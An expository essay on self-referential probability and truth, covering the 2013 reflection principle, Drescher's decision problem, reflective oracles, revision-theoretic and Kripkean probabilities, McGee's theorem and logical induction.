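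The infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a map with these properties on such a set has a point that belongs to its own image. That point is the function we want. The proof also works with only functions where P(H) = 0, only those where P(H) = 1/2 or only those where P(H) = 1, so the truth-teller can have any of these three values.

Kripke also proved that a fixed point exists, but he built it in stages, starting with no sentences counted as true or false, and this construction produces the least fixed point. Kakutani's theorem provides no such procedure and does not single out one of the many reflective functions. No computer program could calculate any of them exactly, because a program that computed a coherent function for arithmetic could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is impossible. Logical induction is computable,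 but its probabilities are not coherent at any finite time, and those for sentences like G only approach 0.3, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) shows.

### Self-trust and Drescher's decision problem

P satisfies the reflection principle but assigns probability 0 to the general statement of that principle in its own language. The one-way principle still forces P(K) to be 1, where K is again the sentence "Pr('K') < 1". If the general principle held inside the language, Pr('K') < 1 would imply Pr('K') = 1, so Pr('K') could not be below 1 and K would be false. Since P gives K probability 1, it must give the general principle probability 0.

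*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) derives a related result without infinitesimals. A minimal theory of probability becomes inconsistent when it is given the axiom "if a sentence has probability 1, then the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1". The original theory could still have a model in which every instance of the axiom is true. Here too, the problem arises when the theory itself asserts a principle about its own probabilities.

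This is a problem for the original purpose, because trusting a successor means holding a general belief about its reasoning. Yudkowsky said that the Löbian obstacle remained. Before claiming to have removed it, he wanted a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it.

Gary Drescher, in a comment on the post, raised a problem that arises even without self-modification. Let G now be "Pr('G') < 0.1", so that P(G) = 0.1, and suppose an agent has two options:

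| Action | Payoff if G is true | Payoff if G is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 |

With a 0.1 chance of G, action A is worth 9 on average, and the agent should take it. But suppose the agent calculates the value of each action using the probability Pr assigns to G conditional on that action. Drescher described a function P that seems coherent and reflective, under which the agent takes B. P gives B probability 1 and A probability 0, and it gives probability 1 to the statement that G is more likely than not conditional on A. By that estimate A is worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B and never finds out that the estimate was wrong.

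Benya Fallenstein, who had run into similar problems, replied that the reflection principle is too weak for this kind of agent. If the agent never takes A, then P gives A probability 0, but the principle requires only that Pr('A') be smaller than every positive fraction, so it may be a positive infinitesimal. The probability of G conditional on A is then a ratio of two infinitesimals, which can take any value. An error too small to affect any unconditional probability can therefore change the agent's decision.

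Fallenstein also pointed out that strengthening the principle is difficult. If we require the distribution to remain reflective when we condition on A, it describes a world in which the agent correctly sees that A is not its best action and takes it anyway, which contradicts how the agent chooses. Fallenstein suggested evaluating each action's payoff directly, without conditioning on the agent's taking it. Several agents that reason this way and know the game play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

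### A version that arithmetic can define

In the 2013 theorem, Pr is a new symbol, and T has no axioms about it. Christiano asked whether P could instead describe itself through an arithmetic formula that defines it. Sam Eisenstat and a co-author answered yes in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*. Their function is limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that converge on each value, though it can't determine how close a given guess is.

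T might prove something about the formula that conflicts with the reflection axioms. To prevent this, the construction first searches for a proof in T that the function does not behave in some particular way on finitely many sentences. If it finds such a proof, the function behaves in exactly that way, so the statement T proved is false. A consistent T therefore contains no such proof, so it does not conflict with the reflection axioms. The second step lists a complete theory of a coherent, reflective function and reads the probabilities off it.

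But then T can't prove much about the particular function, and being able to do so was a main reason for wanting a definition. One reader thought this mattered little as long as the function did not rule out the truth about itself, since an agent could learn the rest by observation.

The weight on nonstandard numbers also matters for definability. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers probability functions that hold the standard interpretation of arithmetic fixed, so that every true arithmetical sentence has probability 1. No arithmetical formula can define such a function for all sentences, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The function of Eisenstat and his co-author can be definable because it does not give every arithmetical truth probability 1.

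### Reflective oracles

In *Topological truth predicates*, Fallenstein (2014) proposed using randomness in place of infinitesimals, an idea taken from game theory. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. No fixed pair of choices is stable, but two players who each choose at random with equal odds have no reason to change. Fallenstein's predicate compares two incompatible statements, such as "A has a higher payoff than B" and "B has a higher payoff than A". It returns 0 if the first is true, 1 if the second is true, and some number between 0 and 1 if neither is. An agent choosing between A and B can use that number as its probability of choosing B. The proof that such a predicate exists again uses Kakutani's theorem and requires open conditions.

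Christiano commented that he and Jessica Taylor had worked out a version for computer programs in April 2013, after discussions with Scott Aaronson. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle, and a reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.

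Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, defines a reflective oracle exactly. The oracle is asked whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability above a rational number p. For each program and input there is a number q such that the oracle answers yes if p is below q and no if p is above q. If p equals q, it may answer at random. For a program that always stops with output 0 or 1, q is the probability of output 1. If the program sometimes runs forever, the oracle can assign the probability of that happening to either output.

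Suppose a program asks a reflective oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 0.3, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below 0.3, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always output 1. The probability is therefore exactly 0.3, and the oracle answers no 30% of the time. P gives G the same probability, but the oracle does not require nonstandard numbers. The oracle has a narrower scope than P, though, since it answers questions about what programs output and does not assign probabilities to every sentence of arithmetic.

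Recent work uses these oracles for agents that predict one another. A player who learns by updating probabilities can learn to predict an opponent only if the player's initial beliefs give some probability to what the opponent actually does. But the opponent's best strategy depends on predictions about the player. In 1993 the economists Kalai and Lehrer asked which sets of strategies contain the best responses to beliefs about opponents who use strategies from the same set. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reflective oracle to construct such a set. The set includes every computable strategy, and also limit-computable strategies that converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even when the players do not know the game.

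*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having each agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two identical copies can therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each would do better by defecting if the other's choice were fixed. Fallenstein's agents would defect because they play Nash equilibria.

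Kusum turned from games to prediction. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits by mixing a very large class of hypotheses, with more weight on those with shorter descriptions. Computing its forecasts generally takes more power than the hypotheses have, so they can't freely use those forecasts. A reflective oracle removes this barrier. Suppose every second bit repeats the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this rule. With a reflective oracle, we can form a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. The hypothesis and the predictor then differ only on the repeated bits. Because the hypothesis is in the class, the predictor's total loss on those bits has a fixed upper limit that depends on the length of the rule's description, and its forecasts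 for them approach certainty.

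## Revision and fixed points applied to an agent's own beliefs

Alice gets her promotion only if her confidence in it is below 1/2, so her confidence undermines itself, as the liar does. Campbell-Moore's thesis describes a contrasting case, a yoga student who can do a handstand if and only if the student is at least 50% confident that it will work. This confidence supports itself, as the truth-teller does, so the student turns out to be right whether completely confident or completely doubtful.

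Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person in Alice's position should never accept the rule linking her promotion to her confidence, because she would be accepting that her own opinion is misleading. That reply does not help with π, the sentence equivalent to "my probability for π is below 1/2", because the equivalence follows from arithmetic and an agent that accepts arithmetic has to accept it. We also cannot always recognize such cases in advance. Campbell-Moore imagines an election candidate who expresses little confidence in whatever the next prime minister says that day, and who then wins.

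Michael Caie argued in 2013 that Alice should care only about how accurate her beliefs would be if she held them. Let x be her degree of belief that she will be promoted and y her degree of belief that she won't, and measure inaccuracy by adding the squared errors. If x is below 1/2, she is promoted, and her inaccuracy is (1 − x)² + y², which is always more than 1/4. If x is 1/2 or more, she isn't promoted, and her inaccuracy is x² + (1 − y)², which has a minimum of 1/4 when x = 1/2 and y = 1. Alice should therefore be half confident that she will be promoted and certain that she won't, which breaks the rule that the two numbers add up to 1. The best she can do while obeying that rule is 1/2 for each, with an inaccuracy of 1/2.

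Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's standard can also require negative degrees of belief, or different degrees for logically equivalent sentences, and that what it requires depends on how we measure inaccuracy. She rejects the standard, and these seem good reasons to do so. She proposes instead that an agent use its current beliefs to judge possible new ones, and suggests a connection with theories that extend revision sequences and Kripke's fixed points to probability.

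### Probability as frequency in a revision sequence

In 2012 the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposed that the probability of a sentence is the proportion of stages in a revision sequence at which it holds. The liar changes value at every revision, so its probability is 1/2. Leitgeb stopped at ω, the first infinite stage. Campbell-Moore continues past it, in a language with a symbol Pr for these probabilities as well as a truth predicate. Stage 0 uses an arbitrary guess, and at each later finite stage n,

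Pr(φ) = (number of stages before n at which φ holds) / n.

To illustrate the rule, take the sentence G from the previous section, "Pr('G') < 0.3", and start with the guess that its probability is 0:

| Stage | Pr(G) | Does G hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 1/2 | no |
| 3 | 1/3 | no |
| 4 | 1/4 | yes |
| 5 | 2/5 | no |
| 6 | 1/3 | no |
| 7 | 2/7 | yes |

These values tend to 0.3. To see why, let s be the number of stages so far at which G held, minus 0.3 times the total number of stages. Pr(G) is below 0.3 exactly when s is negative, and in that case G holds and s rises by 0.7. Otherwise G fails and s falls by 0.3. So s stays between −0.3 and 0.7. At stage n, Pr(G) differs from 0.3 by s/n, which tends to 0 as n grows.

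Campbell-Moore requires the probabilities at a limit stage to have every "closed" property that the earlier stages have settled into. Roughly, a property is closed if it can't be lost by passing to a limit. "Pr(G) is at least 0.29 and at most 0.31" is closed, and so is the same claim for every narrower range around 0.3, so Pr(G) is exactly 0.3 at ω. G is then false, because 0.3 is not below 0.3. The count restarts after each limit stage, so the next values are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and they tend to 0.3 again. The requirement ignores lapses lasting only finitely many stages after a limit, so Pr(G) is 0.3 at every limit stage. An awkward side effect of restarting the count is that every sentence has probability 0 or 1 immediately after a limit.

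The function P that satisfies the 2013 reflection principle also gives G probability 0.3. "0.2999 < Pr('G') < 0.3001" holds at all but finitely many finite stages, so it has probability 1 at ω, as it does under P. The same reasoning shows that the stage-ω probabilities satisfy the reflection principle for every sentence whose frequency converges. These probabilities also suggest a more concrete way to understand the infinitesimals in the 2013 result. Let Z again be "Pr('Z') = 0". If Pr('Z') starts at 0, Z holds at stage 0 and fails at every later finite stage, so its probability at stage n is 1/n. At ω its probability is 0, while "Pr('Z') > 0" has probability 1, and so does "Pr('Z') < 1/k" for every whole number k. P gives the same answers, but under P, Pr('Z') has to be a single positive number smaller than every 1/k, whereas in the revision sequence it is an ordinary fraction that keeps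 shrinking.

Not every frequency converges. *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2018) describes a sentence that changes value only at stages 3, 9, 27 and so on, so its frequency keeps swinging between at least 2/3 and at most 1/3. The sentence's value can depend on the stage because, if "true" applies to nothing at stage 0, the stage number is the number of times we can add "is true" to "0 = 0" and still have a truth. Whatever probability the limit rule assigns to this sentence, the reflection principle fails for any narrow enough interval around that value, because the frequency is often outside the interval.

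### Convention T for probabilities and McGee's theorem

Leitgeb's aim was to recover something like the T-biconditionals. No classical language can make all of them true, but all of them can hold for probabilities. His Probabilistic Convention T says that, for every sentence φ,

Pr(φ) = Pr('φ' is true).

At each stage after the first, "'φ' is true" has the value that φ had one stage earlier. Over n stages, the frequencies with which φ and "'φ' is true" hold differ by at most 1/n, so in the limit they are equal. Convention T also gives the probability of the liar sentence, λ, without counting stages. λ and its negation must both have probability 1/2, because "λ is true" has the same probability as λ and is equivalent to its negation.

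This approach gives up countable additivity, the rule that lets us calculate the probability of "some number has property F" from the probabilities of longer and longer lists of cases. The rule fails because of a sentence that Vann McGee used in 1985, which also causes the failure of T# described earlier. This sentence, γ, is equivalent to "some sentence in the series 'γ is true', ''γ is true' is true', and so on, is false".

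Suppose γ fails at some stage with a predecessor. Then every sentence in the series holds at that stage. Since the first holds, γ held one stage earlier. Since the others hold, every sentence in the series also held one stage earlier, so γ failed then. This is a contradiction, so γ holds at every stage that has a predecessor. The sentences in the series then become true one by one, as on the earlier list. At ω, each of them has probability 1, and so does the claim that at least one of them is false.

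McGee's more general theorem shows that any theory of truth with a few natural principles proves γ and every sentence in the series. One such principle is that if every instance of a generalisation is true, so is the generalisation. Such a theory is ω-inconsistent, so although no ordinary contradiction follows from it, it cannot be correct about the standard numbers. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, adapt the argument to show that a countably additive theory of self-applicable probability is consistent but ω-inconsistent. Unless we give up classical logic or exact probabilities, it seems we have to weaken either countable additivity or the link with the standard numbers. Leitgeb keeps the standard numbers, and the 2013 function keeps countable additivity over theories. *How to express self-referential probability* points out that both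 have a similar defect. They can give probability 1 to the claim that some number has a property, while giving probability 0 to the claim that any particular finite list contains such a number.

Campbell-Moore and her co-authors later kept both by allowing infinitesimals in the probabilities themselves. They take finite samples of stages from a transfinite revision sequence, measure how often a sentence holds in each sample, and use an ultrafilter to decide which collections of samples count as "enough". One version gives ordinary real numbers as probabilities and, with a suitable ultrafilter, satisfies Convention T exactly, but it is not countably additive. The other allows infinitesimal differences and satisfies a strong form of infinite additivity, but Convention T holds only up to an infinitesimal. Both can give a probability of 1, or infinitesimally close to 1, to the earlier sentence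 U, which is plainly correct but can be false at every finite stage.

These numbers describe the behaviour of sentences, not anyone's uncertainty about the world. "The coin will land heads" has the same truth value at every stage, so its frequency is 0 or 1. Campbell-Moore and colleagues suggest that rational degrees of belief might be weighted averages of these frequencies, with weights that reflect the agent's uncertainty about them. An agent that knew the liar's frequency was 1/2 would then believe the liar to degree 1/2.

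### Several worlds and several agents

Campbell-Moore's second construction is closer to ordinary belief. It starts with a set of possible worlds, which can differ in facts such as coin tosses and promotions. Each world has a measure of how much weight the agent there gives to every world. At each stage, the agent's probability for a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where the sentence was true at the previous stage. With a separate measure for each agent, the same language can describe what Alice believes about her boss's beliefs.

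Suppose Alice is certain of her own situation, and so gives all the weight to one world. If her starting probability for promotion is 0, the promotion sentence holds, so her next probability is 1. The sentence then fails, so the next is 0, and the probabilities keep alternating. An average that does not change when we shift the sequence by one stage gives 1/2, and Campbell-Moore uses averages of this type at limit stages. But 1/2 isn't a fixed point either, because Alice is not promoted at 1/2, so one more revision takes her probability back to 0.

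We can revise knowledge in the same way by saying that an agent knows a sentence at one stage if it held at the previous stage in every world the agent can't rule out. Let σ be "Ann does not know σ". If nobody knows anything at first, σ holds in every world, so Ann knows it at the next stage. That makes σ false, so one stage later she no longer knows it. At every other stage Ann "knows" something false, which suggests that the stages are steps in a calculation rather than states of knowledge. With two agents the cycle can be longer. Let A be "Bob knows B" and B be "Ann does not know A". From the same start, A and B go through all four combinations of true and false before repeating.

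### Probabilities with gaps

*How to express self-referential probability* also uses possible worlds, but builds up probabilities as Kripke built up truth. At the start, no sentence about truth or probability has a value. "Pr(φ) ≥ a" becomes true when φ is already true in worlds with a total weight of at least a, and false when φ is already false in worlds with a total weight of more than 1 − a. The process continues until it reaches a fixed point, where the lowest possible probability for φ is the total weight of the worlds where φ is true, and the highest is the total weight of the worlds where φ is not false.

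For the sentence "the coin lands heads", where the coin is fair, the lower and upper probabilities are both 1/2. The sentence "the coin lands heads or the liar is true" is true if the coin lands heads and undefined if it lands tails, so its probability ranges from 1/2 to 1. For π the range is from 0 to 1.

The gaps make it possible to keep an exact principle of introspection. The usual version says that if Pr(φ) ≥ a, then the agent is certain that Pr(φ) ≥ a, and a companion principle says the same for "Pr(φ) is not at least a". Together with the axioms of probability, these lead to the contradiction about π. Campbell-Moore restates the first principle with a truth predicate:

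If "Pr(φ) ≥ a" is true, then Pr('Pr(φ) ≥ a') = 1.

We can do the same for the companion principle. Once the construction has reached its fixed point, we can reason about it in classical logic, as in Kripke's closed-off language. The statement "Pr(π) ≥ 1/2" has not become true, so in classical logic we can say that Pr(π) is not at least 1/2. The old companion principle would then make the agent certain of this, and therefore of π. The new one does not apply, because "Pr(π) is not at least 1/2" has not become true in the construction either.

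The 2013 reflection principle keeps exact probabilities but lets an agent describe them only to within an open interval. Campbell-Moore's version lets an agent describe its probabilities exactly, where they exist. It can also have standard arithmetic and a suitable form of countable additivity. But it does not assign probability 1 to "the liar is true or it is not", and a range from 0 to 1 gives Alice no guidance. The theory's axioms are complete only with an inference rule that has infinitely many premises, which no real reasoner could apply in full.

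A variant in the thesis replaces ranges with sets of probability functions. A set is stable if revising each of its members gives back the same set. For Alice, suppose one function assigns probability 0 to promotion and another assigns it probability 1. Each revises to the other, so the set containing both is stable and is therefore a fixed point, even though neither function is. Campbell-Moore takes this as an argument that rational agents may have imprecise beliefs, represented by several probability functions at once.

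Cieśliński and colleagues show that exact probabilities and classical logic allow little introspection. They consider systems that can conclude that anything they prove has probability 1. No such system can consistently have either the axiom "if φ has probability below 1, then it is certain that φ has probability below 1" or its converse. Such a system can have "if it is certain that φ is certain, then φ is certain".

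A consistent system of this kind also cannot prove the general statement "everything I prove has probability 1". Suppose it could, and take a sentence equivalent to "this system proves me, but I do not have probability 1". The general statement refutes this sentence, so the system can prove that the sentence has probability 0 and, by the general statement, that the sentence is not one of its theorems. Since an inconsistent system proves every sentence, the system has then proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. This is close to the Löbian obstacle, because the system can endorse each of its theorems but not its theorems in general.

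### Prices that refer to themselves

The constructions so far assume unlimited reasoning. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm whose beliefs improve from day to day. It treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on day n is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence that day. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

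For each day n, let Gₙ be the sentence "the price of Gₙ on day n is below 0.3". If the price were clearly below 0.3, Gₙ would be true and a share in it would pay $1, so traders would buy and push the price up. If the price were clearly above 0.3, the share would pay nothing, so they would sell and push it down. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n price of Gₙ tends to 0.3. The price ends up so close to 0.3 that traders can't tell which side it is on, and Gₙ looks 30% likely to them. The researchers compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely you think it is that, at 10 tomorrow morning, your confidence in this very claim will be below 80%.

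A logical inductor also learns which range its own prices are in, with a margin of error that shrinks over time, and it generally trusts its future beliefs, except about paradoxes. Suppose a sentence says that its own future price will be below 0.5. The inductor gives the sentence a probability near 0 given that the price will be exactly 0.5, but a probability of about 0.5 given only that the price will be extremely close to 0.5.

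The numbered days work differently from revision stages. In a revision sequence, one sentence holds at some stages and fails at others, and its probability depends on earlier stages. Each Gₙ is a new sentence with a permanent truth value, which anyone with enough computing power can work out after day n. Gₙ also refers to the price on the same day, so dating the beliefs doesn't remove the circularity. The algorithm handles this by searching for prices at which the traders can gain almost nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, and a brute-force search finds a good enough approximation. Each day's prices are therefore roughly a fixed point, and the learning happens across days.

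The table compares the accounts. For those that use probabilities, the liar-type sentence is "my probability is below 0.3" and the truth-teller-type sentence is "my probability is at least 1/2".

| Account | Liar type | Truth-teller type |
|---|---|---|
| Kripke's fixed points | undefined in all of them | undefined in the least, true or false in others |
| Revision theory of truth | changes at every ordinary revision | keeps its starting value |
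| 2013 reflection principle | 0.3 | 0, 1/2 or 1 |
| Revision with frequencies | 0.3 at limit stages | 0 or 1, depending on the first guess |
| Kripkean probability, least fixed point | anything from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Logical induction | tends to 0.3 | not covered by the theorem about Gₙ |

Three very different methods give 0.3 because each raises the probability when it is too low and lowers it when it is too high. They differ on the truth-teller. Frequencies rule out 1/2 because a first guess of 1/2 makes the sentence hold at stage 0 and every later stage.

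### How far the two literatures are connected

There is little direct evidence that the revision theory influenced this work on reasoning agents. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Gupta and Belnap's book only in a list of works on the liar, and they cite Campbell-Moore and Christiano's group as examples of how to formalise introspection. The clearest technical borrowing was from the work on agents into the revision theory. Campbell-Moore's limit rule uses much the same notion of closeness between probability functions as the 2013 existence proof, and she says she learned from that work that finite additivity is a closed property.

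When Yudkowsky announced the 2013 result, one reader asked in the comments whether there was a mathematics of statements whose truth values change, in which the liar would be a "2-part cycle", and another pointed to the revision theory. A third, who had not heard of the theory, doubted that it would help, because truth that changes over time should reduce to a timeless predicate with a date attached, unless the predicate could not mention the date. That fairly describes the difficulty with Gₙ, which mentions its own day. The revision theory avoids this difficulty because "true" at one stage always refers to the truth values assigned at the stage before, and the language has no word for truth at the current stage.
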